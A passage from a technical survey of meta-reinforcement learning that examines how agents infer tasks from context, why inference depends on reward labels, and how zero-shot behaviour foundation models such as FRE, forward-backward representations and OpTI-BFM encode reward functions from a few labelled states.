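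With the filter, the agent learns nothing from failure. If a goal is equally likely to be in any of ten places, an agent that rules out each place it has searched needs 5.5 attempts on average, while one that forgets its failures and picks a place at random each time needs 10. The return score would also discard an episode spent reading the map in Liu and colleagues' bus problem, since reading a map earns no reward. As Wang and colleagues acknowledge, the score suits data from competent policies, because in random data a low return doesn't mean that an episode is unfamiliar.

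### Keeping the task and dropping the behaviour

IDAQ's encoder comes from FOCAL, which Li, Yang and Luo introduced in 2020. FOCAL trains its encoder separately from the critic, using a contrastive loss, which compares pairs of embeddings. The loss is the squared distance between two embeddings if they come from the same task, and roughly one divided by that squared distance if they come from different tasks. For embeddings from different tasks, the loss is therefore about 100 at a distance of 0.1 but only 0.25 at a distance of 2. Minimizing the loss pulls each task's embeddings into a tight cluster and pushes the clusters apart.

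In the corridor, however, an encoder can minimise this loss using only the robot's position. FOCAL learns to separate datasets, which is the same as separating tasks only if the behaviour policies don't differ in some more obvious way.

UNICORN, a framework that Li and colleagues published in 2024, makes this precise with mutual information. I(Z; X) measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other. UNICORN splits the context X into a part that depends on behaviour, X_b = (s, a), and a part that depends on the task, X_t = (r, s′). The information in an embedding Z then splits as well:

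I(Z; X) = I(Z; X_t | X_b) + I(Z; X_b)

The term I(Z; X_t | X_b) is what the rewards and next states add once the states and actions are known. As Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Scrutinize What We Ignore*, the information that Z contains about the true task M lies between this term and the total:

I(Z; X_t | X_b) ≤ I(Z; M) ≤ I(Z; X)

FOCAL maximizes the upper bound, which also increases when the encoder recognizes behaviour. VariBAD predicts rewards and next states from states, actions and z, which raises the lower bound. UNICORN's main version combines this kind of prediction with FOCAL's loss. CSRO, a related method, adds a penalty to FOCAL's loss for information in z about states and actions.

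In the corridor, let Z be the task label and the two tasks equally likely. In the original data, the robot's position determines the label, so I(Z; X_b) is one bit and I(Z; X_t | X_b), the information the reward adds, is zero. Suppose relabelling then gives each task an equal mix of left and right walks. Position is now independent of the label, but position and reward together determine it. I(Z; X_b) is therefore zero and the useful term, I(Z; X_t | X_b), is one bit, which leaves the total unchanged.

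A better loss can stop the encoder from using the wrong cue, but it cannot add a contrast that is missing from the data. If the data are completely ambiguous, the useful term is zero for every encoder. In practice most datasets are only partly ambiguous, because training logs include early exploration in which the agent visited other tasks' goals.

### An embedding that moves during training

Zhang and colleagues study a different problem with a similar name, task representation shift. Offline methods typically alternate between updating the encoder and updating the policy. Each encoder update changes the embeddings that the policy has just learned to use, and a large enough change can cancel the policy's progress. Zhang and colleagues derive a lower bound on the improvement from one round of updates. The bound is lower the further the embeddings have moved and the further they are from the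 ideal ones.

Their remedy is to change how often the encoder updates. They compared the usual schedule of one encoder update per policy update with four alternatives, using three encoder losses and eight random seeds. The usual schedule never gave the best final performance, though it would come first only a fifth of the time even if all five schedules were equally good. Updating the encoder once every two or three policy updates helped more often than updating it several times in a row. Training the encoder fully in advance and freezing it did clearly worse on the ant-direction problem, so stability alone is not enough. All these tests used stored context, so they don't show whether a better schedule helps with context shift.

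Zhang and colleagues also found that embeddings with less distinct clusters sometimes led to higher returns. Researchers often present two-dimensional plots of well-separated clusters as evidence for an encoder, and this finding weakens that evidence.

### Offline encoders in 2026

Two recent systems train the encoder as part of a world model, a network that predicts how the environment will develop. Nakhaei, Scannell and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning*, published in March, argue that predicting one step ahead, as UNICORN does, may miss differences between tasks that build up over time. Their model compresses each state into a latent vector x and predicts the next five latent vectors and rewards, feeding each predicted vector back in to make the next prediction. The loss is

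Σₕ γʰ (‖x̂ₜ₊ₕ₊₁ − xₜ₊ₕ₊₁‖² + (r̂ₜ₊ₕ − rₜ₊ₕ)²)

where hats mark predictions and h runs from 0 to 4. The encoder has to supply a z that makes the whole sequence come out right. The model never reconstructs the original state, so it can leave out details that don't matter for prediction. Without the reward term, it could reach zero loss by mapping every state to the same vector.

Nakhaei and colleagues also bound the error in the estimated value of a policy by

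ε_R/(1 − γ) + γR_max ε_P/(1 − γ)²

where ε_R and ε_P are the errors in predicted rewards and transitions, and R_max is the largest possible reward. With γ = 0.99, the multipliers are 100 for ε_R and 9,900 · R_max for ε_P, so small errors about the dynamics can matter a great deal. Each ε adds up three sources: compressing the state, modelling the environment and inferring the task. When they measured these separately, task inference was the largest in most experiments.

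In tests where agents gathered their own context, combining temporal consistency with a contrastive loss improved adaptation to new tasks across nine locomotion and control problems and 30 Meta-World problems. Entirely new kinds of Meta-World task remained difficult for every method.

In *Behavior-Invariant Task Representation Learning with Transformer-based World Models for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (June 2026), Qian, Zhang and colleagues try to remove the behaviour policy's influence from z. Their system, MetaSTAR, uses a transformer to predict the next latent state from past latent states and actions, and z summarizes the information the transformer has extracted from the sequence. FOCAL's loss keeps the z values of different tasks apart. MetaSTAR also trains its policy on trajectories generated by the world model, with a critic that lowers the value of actions the data don't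 support.

Their experiments test the agent both with stored context and with context it gathered itself, so the drop in return directly measures context shift. In each cell below, the return with stored context comes first.

| Problem | FOCAL | UNICORN | MetaSTAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, direction | 194 → 115 | 210 → 140 | 236 → 230 |
| Cheetah, target speed | −36 → −57 | −32 → −56 | −33 → −60 |
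| Cheetah, target speed, sparse reward | 242 → 196 | 238 → 212 | 296 → 260 |
| Point robot, sparse reward | 28 → 5 | 40 → 6 | 42 → 21 |

MetaSTAR nearly eliminates the drop on the ant problem but has no advantage on the cheetah with dense reward. On the sparse point robot, it does far better than the other methods but still loses half its return. These figures come from three random seeds. Removing either the world-model loss or the cautious critic generally lowered performance, so better inference accounts for only part of the gain.

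Qian and colleagues prove that if the world model's prediction error is at most ε, two behaviour policies on the same task produce distributions over z whose total variation distance is less than √(2ε). But the training loss does not penalise errors below 1, and at ε = 1 the bound is 1.41. Total variation distance never exceeds 1, so a bound of 1.41 rules nothing out. The experiments are therefore better evidence for MetaSTAR than the theorem is.

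### Tasks outside the training distribution

When a new task falls outside the family of training tasks, the agent can infer the wrong task even from perfect data. For example, a cheetah trained on target speeds from 0 to 3 might be given a target of −2, with a reward of minus the distance between its speed and the target. Standing still earns −2, as it would if the target were 2. Because the training tasks include 2 but not −2, the agent runs forward. At a speed of 2 it earns −4, although no training task gives less than −2 at that speed. The exact posterior now assigns zero probability to every training task, but a trained encoder still outputs an embedding. PEARL's can look confident, because its variance shrinks with every added transition, even if no training task could have produced that transition.

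Correcting the belief would not be enough, because the policy has learned what to do only for embeddings of the training tasks. Even if the encoder produced the right z for a target of −2, the policy would have had no reason to learn to run backwards for it.

In a separate experiment, Qian and colleagues found that MetaSTAR's return on the ant fell from 269 on familiar directions to 59 on directions outside the training range, while FOCAL's fell from 75 to 0. On the sparse point robot, MetaSTAR's return fell from 36 to 7, no better than FOCAL's. Invariance to behaviour evidently helps little when the goal is somewhere the agent never learned to reach.

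Published out-of-distribution tests vary a lot in difficulty. Some of Nakhaei and colleagues' out-of-distribution cheetah speeds lie in gaps between the training ranges, so they only require interpolation. Their ant trains on angles from −π to π, which is a full circle, so the "new" angles beyond π are headings it has trained on.

MIER, which Mendonca and colleagues proposed in 2020, is designed to correct both the belief and the policy. It meta-trains a model of rewards and dynamics that adapts to a new task by gradient descent, as MAML does. Because this is ordinary supervised learning, the model can keep improving on a task unlike any in training, which a fixed encoder cannot do. MIER then takes stored data from the training tasks, replaces the rewards and next states with the adapted model's predictions, and continues training the policy on the relabelled data. In the cheetah example,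 old records of backward stumbling would receive high rewards, and the policy could learn from them to run backwards.

Unlike Dorfman and colleagues' relabelling, this works without a known reward function and covers changes in dynamics. But the adapted model must be accurate in states that the new context may not include. If the cheetah has only run forward, its experience doesn't show whether the reward keeps rising as velocity drops below zero or peaks at zero. Adapting the model also requires rewards in the context.

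## Why does inferring an objective depend on reward, and who can supply it?

Nearly every method described so far, including MIER, needs rewards in its context before it can adapt to a new objective. This need follows from the posterior formula, so a better encoder would not remove it.

### When reward is the only evidence

When tasks start in the same way and share their dynamics, the P factors in Humplik and colleagues' formula are the same for every w and cancel, leaving only the prior and the reward factors R. If the agent can't observe the rewards, the R factors drop out too, so the belief p(w | τ) stays equal to the prior p(w).

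For example, a robot can visit four places, A, B, C and D. One is the goal and gives a reward of 1, and the other three give 0. At the start, each place is equally likely to be the goal.

| Places visited so far | Belief if the robot observes rewards | Belief if the rewards are hidden |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/4 each | 1/4 each |
| A, no reward | 1/3 each for B, C and D | 1/4 each |
| A and B, no reward | 1/2 each for C and D | 1/4 each |
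| A, B and C, no reward | D is certain | 1/4 each |

If rewards are hidden, the robot can guess the goal correctly only one time in four, however long it explores. Any history it can collect is equally probable under all four tasks, so a larger network or a longer memory would not improve its guess. An exploration bonus like MetaCURE's would be zero everywhere, because knowing the task would not help predict the next state.

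The cancellation fails if anything else the agent observes depends on the goal. The agent could get evidence about the goal from a visible marker there or from the actions of a person who knows where it is. An episode that ends when the robot reaches the goal would also provide evidence, because the ending is a transition that differs between tasks. In each case, someone still has to supply information about the goal in a form other than reward.

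### When transitions are enough

When tasks differ in their dynamics, however, an agent can tell them apart without a reward. If a robot's left and right motors may be swapped, its first step shows whether they are. *NoRML* (Yang, Caluwaerts and colleagues, 2019) builds a method on this observation. A robot that always has to run forward should not need a reward to notice that a motor has failed, because the failure shows in the relation between its actions and its movements.

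NoRML changes MAML's adaptation step. MAML weights each action by its advantage, an estimate from the rewards of how much better the action was than the policy's usual behaviour. NoRML replaces this estimate with a network A_ψ that takes only the state, the action and the next state:

θ′ = θ + θ_offset + α Σ A_ψ(s, a, s′) ∇log π(a | s)

The learned offset lets the agent explore with one set of weights and start adapting from another. Meta-training adjusts A_ψ so that the policy does well after the update, so A_ψ's outputs can differ greatly from true advantages. Yang and colleagues tested NoRML on a point robot whose actions came out in the wrong direction, a pole-balancing cart with a biased sensor, and a cheetah with wiring errors. NoRML adapted from a single trial without reward, and in most cases it ended up performing better than MAML. *Unsupervised Meta-Testing with Conditional Neural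 Processes for Hybrid Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2025) continues this line of work.

NoRML still uses reward in meta-training. It can then adapt without reward because the objective never changes, so the weights already encode "run forward". If both the objective and the dynamics vary, transitions identify the dynamics but don't change the agent's belief about the objective, unless objective and dynamics are correlated in the training tasks.

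### Three uses of reward

Most systems use reward to train the policy, train the encoder and identify the task during adaptation. A system that drops one of these uses can easily be called reward-free, even though it still uses reward for the other two.

Humplik and colleagues used task descriptions instead of reward as the encoder's training target, but their policy still learns from returns, and their belief network takes rewards as input in a new task. Pong and colleagues' SMAC does part of its training without true rewards, but it needs them in its stored data and in every new task.

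Ren, Liu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Efficient Meta Reinforcement Learning for Preference-based Fast Adaptation* that existing techniques can already replace designed rewards in meta-training with automatically generated ones. Adapting to a new task without designed rewards remained difficult. Their system, ANOLE, adapts by asking a person to compare trajectories instead of using reward, but it still uses reward in meta-training.

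| System | Training the policy | Training the part that estimates the task | Identifying a new objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEARL | Reward | Reward | Reward |
| Belief network | Reward | Task labels, with rewards as input | Reward |
| SMAC | Reward, then generated reward | Reward | Reward |
| ANOLE | Reward | Comparisons computed from reward | Comparisons |

PEARL's semicircle experiment also shows that these uses are separate, since the agent was trained with a dense reward but identified the goal from a sparse one. The distinction matters because different people have to supply the rewards. A developer provides them for meta-training once, usually in a simulator that generates them without extra effort. The rewards for adaptation have to come from wherever the agent is working, and each new task requires more of them.

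### How many labels does adaptation take?

In Rakelly and colleagues' main evaluation, every episode lasts 200 steps, and PEARL's score is its average return once its context holds two trajectories. PEARL therefore uses 400 reward labels for each new task, or 12,000 for a problem with 30 test tasks. By comparison, a single MAML update can use up to 4,000.

Pong and colleagues think a person could reasonably label a handful of trajectories by hand. Whether that is true depends on the reward. In their robot-arm problem, the reward has only two values, so a person could mark the moment the drawer opens and let a program fill in the other labels. For the cheetah, a person would have to estimate the error in its speed at every step. At two seconds each, 400 estimates would take over 13 minutes, and they would be inaccurate.

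The count also reflects how many labels the evaluation used, which may be far more than inference needs. In the target-speed example, two exact rewards were enough. So getting enough labels may be easier than getting labels whose meaning matches how the encoder uses them.

### What people's ratings measure

An encoder trained on simulated rewards treats each reward as a fixed function of the state and action. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested whether people's ratings work the same way. Participants trained a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain cells, and rated each step on a slider from −50 to 50. The dog actually followed a script. For two episodes it behaved badly, passably or well, depending on the group. In the third it behaved passably for everyone, so all the groups rated the same first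 step in that episode.

People who had watched a bad dog gave that step a mean rating of +9.8, while those who had watched a passable one gave it −18.3 and those who had watched a good one gave it −10.8. Ratings also varied widely within each group, with standard deviations between 20 and 25. No reward function of the state and action can give the same step both a positive and a negative value.

MacGlashan and colleagues argue that ratings are closer to an advantage:

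A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q is the expected return from taking action a, and V is the expected return from the learner's usual behaviour. As the learner comes to choose the best action every time, V rises to equal Q and the advantage falls to zero. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) reports a similar pattern in human trainers, who gave almost no feedback once the agent was behaving correctly.

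This is sensible teaching, but it misleads an agent that treats silence as a reward of zero. Suppose C is the goal in the four-place example, and a person praises the robot on its first visit to C but says nothing on its second. The context now contains rewards of both 1 and 0 for C, which fits none of the four tasks.

Human feedback also arrives late, usually by 0.2 to 0.8 seconds according to MacGlashan and colleagues. Their robot made a decision every 33 milliseconds, so it had made about 6 to 24 more decisions by the time a rating arrived.

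Algorithms designed for human feedback can cope with much of this. TAMER, which learns a model of a trainer's feedback, spreads each response over several earlier steps according to the probable delay. The version described in *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) also stops learning while the trainer is silent. One of the researchers used it to train a video-game agent to about 120 points in 12 episodes, while a standard algorithm took about 500 episodes to score similarly. In the main experiment, 561 museum visitors trained agents by pressing keys for +1 or −1. The number of steps that received feedback rose early in the session and then fell sharply.

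So people's feedback can be very informative, but it is a mistake to feed it to an encoder as if it were the simulator's reward. One could instead train an encoder on simulated feedback with realistic delays and silences, but that requires a good model of how people respond.

### The problem of scale

Doubling every reward in an ordinary reinforcement learning problem leaves the best policy unchanged, but it can change which task an agent infers, because the agent uses the size of each reward as evidence.

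If the cheetah's target speed is 1.5, the correct reward is −0.5 at a speed of 1.0 and −0.3 at 1.2. A user who wants the same speed but rates on a scale twice as wide gives −1.0 and −0.6. On the training scale, the first rating implies a target of 0 or 2.0, and the second implies 0.6 or 1.8. The best single fit is 1.9. This estimate looks normal because it is within the training range of 0 to 2, so the cheetah starts running too fast. Further ratings would conflict with the estimate, but no target speed on the training scale would fit all of them.

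Dong and colleagues point out that in-context reinforcement learning needs rewards that mean the same thing in every environment, which is a stronger requirement than that they be informative. Asking a person to compare two trajectories avoids the problem, because doubling the scale of that person's rewards does not change which one they prefer.

Asking a teacher for fewer scores doesn't solve the problem of inconsistent scoring. In *Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores* (2023), a teacher gives one score to a whole 300-step episode, and the method matched or beat a comparison-based one that received more than three times as much feedback. But the teacher was a script that computed its scores from the true reward, so its standards never changed. *Improving interactive reinforcement learning* (2019) suggests that this matters. It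 varied how often a trainer gave feedback and how consistent the feedback was. Consistency had a much larger effect, and when it was poor, more feedback slightly lowered the reward.

### Rewards written by hand

A person could write a reward function once instead of rating behaviour, and a program could then supply as many labels as the agent needs. But it is hard to write a function that captures what the person wants.

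*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) trained agents on nine flawed rewards in four environments and scored the agents by the true reward. Some of the flawed rewards gave the right considerations the wrong weights, such as commute time against acceleration. Others measured the wrong thing, or measured the right thing over too small an area. The true reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four it fell abruptly as the agents became more capable.

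Automated reward design has similar failures. *Causal Reward World Models* (2026) examined rewards that two language-model systems, Eureka and URDP, wrote for 20 dexterous manipulation tasks. Agents could score highly while failing the task under 10.4% of Eureka's rewards and 4.7% of URDP's. In addition, 21.2% of Eureka's rewards and 12.6% of URDP's gave no useful learning signal.

In these experiments the agent trains on the flawed reward. A meta-trained agent can go wrong faster, because it only needs to identify a task it has already practised. Suppose a traffic controller has learned to serve many trade-offs between commute time and smooth driving. If someone gives it a reward function that puts too much weight on commute time, the controller will correctly infer that weight and competently pursue the wrong objective.

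*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines a reward as misspecified when it fails to preserve the true objective's order of preference. Task inference requires more than a correct order. The user with the doubled scale ranks every speed correctly, so the ratings are not misspecified in this sense, but they still lead the encoder to the wrong target.

One response is to treat the written reward as evidence too. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) observe that designers write a reward with particular situations in mind. Their method infers which true objectives could have led a designer to choose that reward for the training environment. In a new environment, such as one with unfamiliar terrain, the agent plans cautiously because it is still uncertain about the objective. This is also task inference, with a likelihood that allows for the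 designer's mistakes.

### What if the designer already knows the reward?

In simulation and in many engineered tasks, the designer does know the reward. This seems largely true of meta-training, where a simulator can compute the distance to a goal at every step. The benchmark results in this field depend on that computation.

Writing a reward function by hand so that an agent can adapt to a new task partly defeats the purpose of inferring the task. Anyone who can write the reward function for a new cheetah task already knows the target speed and could give that number to the policy directly, leaving the agent nothing to infer. Inferring an objective from reward is useful mainly when something can measure success but no one can describe the objective in advance. Examples include a game score and a contact sensor that registers when a peg has gone into its hole.

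Such measurements may be unavailable outside the laboratory. Yang and colleagues give the example of a system that tracks how far a robot has walked, which may be missing once the robot is in use. Ren and colleagues consider it unrealistic for a robot that serves untrained users to collect a reward at every step through the user interface.

Even engineers often know less about their rewards than the reply assumes. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports correspondence with researchers about how they had designed theirs. In all eight publications whose authors described the process, the researchers had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the learned policy looked satisfactory. Such a designer knows only that the reward worked in the situations they tried.

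### Can a learned model supply the labels?

A more promising option is to have a learned reward model or success detector provide labels, so that the person needn't label every step. This can greatly reduce the work, but the model must contain some information about the new task. If it computes a label from the state and action alone, without any input that depends on the new objective, it produces the same labels whichever task is true, and those labels cancel from the posterior just as the dynamics do.

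An encoder that treats these labels as if they were true rewards will still infer an objective from them. If the reward model learned from a previous user whose goal was A, the agent will infer A for the next user too.

SMAC's reward decoder avoids this by taking a task embedding as input, but for a new task the agent is still trying to infer that embedding, so it needs some outside evidence. Dong and colleagues' reward estimator uses comparisons between trajectories, and then labels each step with a reward for an ordinary in-context agent. The estimator only has to rank trajectories as the comparisons do, not recover the true reward. Since the agent also trains on the estimator's labels, they have a similar meaning in training and testing. Other systems use a written goal, which a vision-language model compares with images of the agent's behaviour.

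The model can also be wrong. In the four-place example, suppose a success detector errs 10% of the time in each direction, and the agent knows this. One positive signal at A raises the probability of A from 1/4 to 0.9/(0.9 + 3 × 0.1), or 0.75, which is suitably cautious. Three positive signals at A raise it above 0.99.

This is right if the errors are independent, but a learned detector's errors usually aren't. If A merely looks like a goal, the detector will give a positive signal there every time, and each repetition makes the agent more confident in the same mistake. An agent that assumes its labels are perfect does even worse, because one false positive makes it certain of A, and one false negative at the true goal makes it rule that goal out permanently.

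In *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*, Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2025) measured how much wrong reward labels harm the Decision-Pretrained Transformer. They distorted the rewards in 40% of steps in a five-armed bandit. Regret, the total reward lost compared with always choosing the best arm, roughly tripled when the distortions were random and rose about fivefold when they were chosen to do harm. The random case more closely resembles a faulty reward model, because each arm's distortion stayed the same throughout. In a small grid world, random distortion reduced the agent's reward by only about 13%, so the damage depends heavily on the task.

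Further training can partly correct for distorted rewards. Sasnauskas and colleagues continued training the transformer on distorted rewards while still showing it the correct actions, and its regret under harmful distortion fell by more than half. They interpret the result as posterior sampling with a posterior corrected for the distortion. The extra training slightly worsened performance in the bandit when the rewards were accurate, and worsened it more in the grid world. This method requires correct actions for the training tasks, and it can only work if the distorted rewards still differ enough between tasks to tell them apart.

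## Can a reward function be encoded directly from a few labelled states?

The methods described so far learn about a new objective by acting and collecting rewards. If the dynamics never change, an agent can learn in advance how to move around its environment, and a new task then consists only of a new reward function. Someone could convey that function by labelling a few states from the agent's old recordings with their rewards.

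Researchers call this setting zero-shot reinforcement learning. Pre-training on a dataset of states and actions, with no task rewards or division into tasks, produces a behaviour foundation model, a family of policies π(a | s, z) indexed by a task embedding z. For a new task, the agent receives a set of state-reward pairs and computes z from them. "Zero-shot" means that it then acts without further training, though it still needs the reward labels.

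Only the reward function varies, so the agent's estimate of it depends entirely on the labelled states and on the prior, which is the range of reward functions that pre-training prepared the agent for. In meta-training, the prior comes from the training tasks, but here there are no training tasks, so the designer has to invent the prior.

### Functional Reward Encoding

*Unsupervised Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Functional Reward Encodings* (Frans, Park and colleagues, 2024) builds a prior over reward functions by mixing three kinds of random function in equal parts. Goal functions give −1 at every step until the agent reaches a state drawn from the dataset. Linear functions multiply the state's coordinates by random weights between −1 and 1, most of which are set to zero. The rest are small neural networks with random weights. The functions need some structure, because if every state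 had an independent random reward, labels on some states would not help predict the rewards of others.

For each random function η, the method, FRE, draws 32 states from the dataset and computes their rewards. A transformer takes in these 32 pairs as an unordered set and outputs the mean and standard deviation of a Gaussian over z. A decoder receives a sample of z and must predict the rewards of eight other states. The two networks train together to maximize

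E[ Σₖ log q(η(sₖ) | sₖ, z) − 0.01 · KL(p(z | 32 labelled states) ‖ N(0, 1)) ]

where the sum runs over the eight new states and q is the decoder's probability for the correct reward. In practice, the decoder minimizes the squared error of its predictions. As in VariBAD, the KL term penalizes information in z that doesn't improve the predictions.

When the encoder stops improving, FRE freezes it and trains the policy. Frans and colleagues found that freezing the encoder was important for estimating returns correctly. Each training step draws new random reward functions, encodes 32 labelled states for each one, and gives the policy the encoding z as an extra input while improving its return on that function. FRE trains the policy with implicit Q-learning, a standard method for learning from stored data.

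This training avoids the ambiguity that arises in offline meta-reinforcement learning, because FRE draws states for every reward function from the same dataset, so the encoder has to use the rewards. It is in effect the extreme case of Dorfman and colleagues' reward relabelling, because any state can be labelled by any reward function.

### What 32 labels achieved

Frans and colleagues tested FRE on an ant robot in a maze, a robot arm in a kitchen, and the walker and cheetah. They compared it with successor features and forward-backward representations, two methods that describe a reward function by its weights on a set of learned features. Scores run from 0 to 100.

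| Problem | FRE, 32 labels | Forward-backward, 5,120 labels | Successor features, 5,120 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant maze, reaching goals | 48.8 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Ant maze, moving in a direction | 55.2 | 4.8 | 6.5 |
| Ant maze, all tasks | 52.8 | 25.8 | 11.8 |
| Kitchen | 66 | 3 | 1 |
| Walker, velocity | 34 | 64 | 38 |
| Cheetah, velocity | 20 | 51 | 25 |
| Walker and cheetah, all tasks | 51.5 | 43.4 | 40.9 |
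| Average of the three domains | 57 | 24 | 18 |

FRE performed best overall with 160 times fewer labels, but much of its lead comes from the kitchen, where the other two methods barely worked. On the walker and cheetah the averages are much closer, and FRE did clearly worse than forward-backward representations on the velocity tasks. Frans and colleagues gave FRE's encoder the robot's speed as an additional input, so missing information doesn't explain that result. The methods also used different algorithms to train their policies, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the encoding. It also doesn't show that the older methods need 5,120 labels, a number Frans and colleagues chose to match earlier work.

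The choice of prior made a large difference. In the ant maze, an agent trained only on goal functions scored 66.0 at reaching goals but 6.6 at moving in a given direction. Adding linear functions changed these scores to 54.0 and 67.1. Adding random neural networks mainly helped with prescribed paths, such as a loop, and raised the overall score only from 46.9 to 47.3. A designer who expects tasks about position or velocity can add random functions of those quantities. However, Frans and colleagues describe their mixture as somewhat ad hoc and don't know whether a generally good prior exists.

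Goal tasks also require a good choice of states to label. If one state in a hundred counts as the goal, a random draw of 32 states misses it about 72% of the time. Every label is then −1, and the agent learns only that the goal is not among those states. Frans and colleagues therefore always include the goal among the states they encode for a goal function. In a real task, a person could do this only if they already knew which state was the goal.

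### Rewards as weighted sums of features

FRE's encoder can in principle represent any kind of reward function, but nothing guarantees that it will interpret an unfamiliar one sensibly. The older methods restrict the form of the reward and in return get a simple formula for z. They start from a list of d features φ(s), which are numbers computed from the state, such as a robot's speed or its distance from a wall. The method usually learns these features from data. It then assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of them:

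r(s) = z · φ(s) = z₁φ₁(s) + … + z_dφ_d(s)

The successor features of a policy π are the discounted totals of these features that the policy can expect to collect:

ψ^π(s, a) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …]

Since the reward is a weighted sum of features, the return is the same weighted sum of successor features, so Q(s, a) = z · ψ^π(s, a). If a policy keeps the robot's speed at 1 forever and γ is 0.9, the successor feature for speed is 10. The policy's return is then 20 in a task where the weight on speed is 2, and −10 in a task where it is −1. An agent that has learned ψ^π can evaluate the policy π on any new reward function of this form with one multiplication per feature.

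The agent still has to find a good policy. Universal successor features solve this with one network trained for a family of policies, in which π_z is the best policy for the reward z · φ(s). The vector z both describes the reward and selects the policy, so inferring the task means finding z.

Forward-backward representations learn the features and the policies together. They use a product F(s, a, z) · B(s⁺) to approximate how often policy π_z will visit a future state s⁺, with later visits discounted. The task embedding is then the average of B(s) · r(s) over the dataset. Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* that with enough dimensions these representations can encode every reward function, whereas successor features are limited to weighted sums of features chosen beforehand. The advantage is smaller in practice because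 a product with few dimensions only approximates the visits. In a four-room grid with 104 states, where they could compute every error exactly, Di Ventura and colleagues found that the methods had similar total errors from different sources.

*Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Function Encoders*, by Ingebrand, Zhang and Topcu (2024), applies a similar idea to any function that varies between tasks, including the dynamics. Neural networks learn a set of basis functions g₁, g₂, … from example functions, and the coefficient of each basis function is an average over the data:

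cᵢ = (V/N) · Σ f(s) gᵢ(s)

where N is the number of labelled points and V is the volume of the input space. The formula assumes that the points are spread evenly over that space. The encoding is linear, so if f₃ = 2f₁ + f₂, the coefficients of f₃ are twice those of f₁ plus those of f₂. An unseen reward function that is a combination of familiar ones therefore gets a correct embedding, which FRE's transformer can't guarantee. In a version of the game Ms. Pacman with varying objectives, the method had a 20% higher success rate than other multi-task algorithms. But Ingebrand and colleagues need example functions for training, and they assume that data on the new function are already available.

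### Least squares with two features

The usual way to find z from labelled states is least squares, which picks the weights that minimize the total squared difference between z · φ(s) and the labels. Suppose a robot moves on a plane and its two features are its distances east and north of its starting point. A person labels two states on a diagonal road, giving (1, 1) a reward of 1 and (2, 2) a reward of 2.

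The weights z = (1, 0), meaning "go east", fit both labels perfectly. So do (0, 1), "go north", and (3, −2), "go east but avoid the north". The labels fix the sum of the weights at 1 but not the difference between them, and more labels on the diagonal would not help. A single label at (1, 0) would determine the weights, because a reward of 1 there means east and a reward of 0 means north.

To get a unique answer, practitioners usually add a penalty on the size of the weights. The estimate is then

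ẑ = V⁻¹ Σ φ(s) r, where V = I + Σ φ(s)φ(s)ᵀ

and I is the identity matrix. With the two labels on the diagonal, ẑ is (0.45, 0.45), so the robot heads northeast. This looks like a considered compromise, but the even split comes entirely from the penalty.

With d features, least squares needs at least d labelled states with linearly independent feature vectors to determine the reward weights, even if the labels contain no errors. Forward-backward models often use 50 features, so 32 labels would leave at least 18 directions undetermined. FRE can work with 32 because training on random functions has, in effect, taught it which rewards are likely for the unlabelled states. It needs fewer labels when the new task resembles those functions, but it can infer the wrong rewards when the task does not.

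### Choosing which states to label

Instead of labelling a random sample of old states, a person could label the states that would resolve the most uncertainty. The matrix V makes this possible because it records how much evidence there is in each direction. Rupf, Bagatella and colleagues (2025) use it in *Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models*, where an agent starts without labels and receives a reward for each state it visits. Their method, OpTI-BFM, maintains a region of plausible weights around ẑ, namely all z for which

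(z − ẑ)ᵀ V (z − ẑ) ≤ β²

where β sets the size of the region. In the example with two labels on the diagonal, the region extends 0.30β from ẑ along the diagonal but a full β across it, since no label has tested that direction.

At each step, OpTI-BFM looks for the behaviour that would earn the most under the most favourable weights in the region. This amounts to maximizing

ψ(s, z) · ẑ + β · √(ψ(s, z)ᵀ V⁻¹ ψ(s, z))

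The first term is the return the agent expects, and the second is a bonus for behaviour whose return is uncertain. Suppose β is 1 and the robot can go in one of three directions, with the successor features shown below.

| Direction | Successor features | Expected return | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northeast | (7, 7) | 6.4 | 3.0 | 9.3 |
| East | (10, 0) | 4.5 | 7.4 | 11.9 |
| Southeast | (7, −7) | 0.0 | 9.9 | 9.9 |

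Northeast has the highest expected return and southeast would be the most informative. The robot goes east, which is fairly promising and fairly informative. If it then receives a reward of 1 at (1, 0), the estimate moves to (0.65, 0.29), or to (0.29, 0.59) if the reward is 0.

Rupf and colleagues prove that the total return OpTI-BFM loses over n episodes, compared with an agent that knows z from the start, grows at most like d√n, ignoring logarithmic factors, so the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. The proof assumes that

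- the successor features are exact and each policy π_z is optimal for its own z,
- the reward is a weighted sum of the features, apart from random noise,
- the agent finds the exact maximum at every choice,
- the features and the true weights are bounded in size.

The bound also covers only a version that chooses z once per episode, although choosing it at every step led to faster improvement in the experiments. If the successor features are inexact or the reward is not quite linear, the bound gains terms that grow at least as fast as the number of episodes. The average loss may then never disappear, because more data doesn't change what the features can represent.

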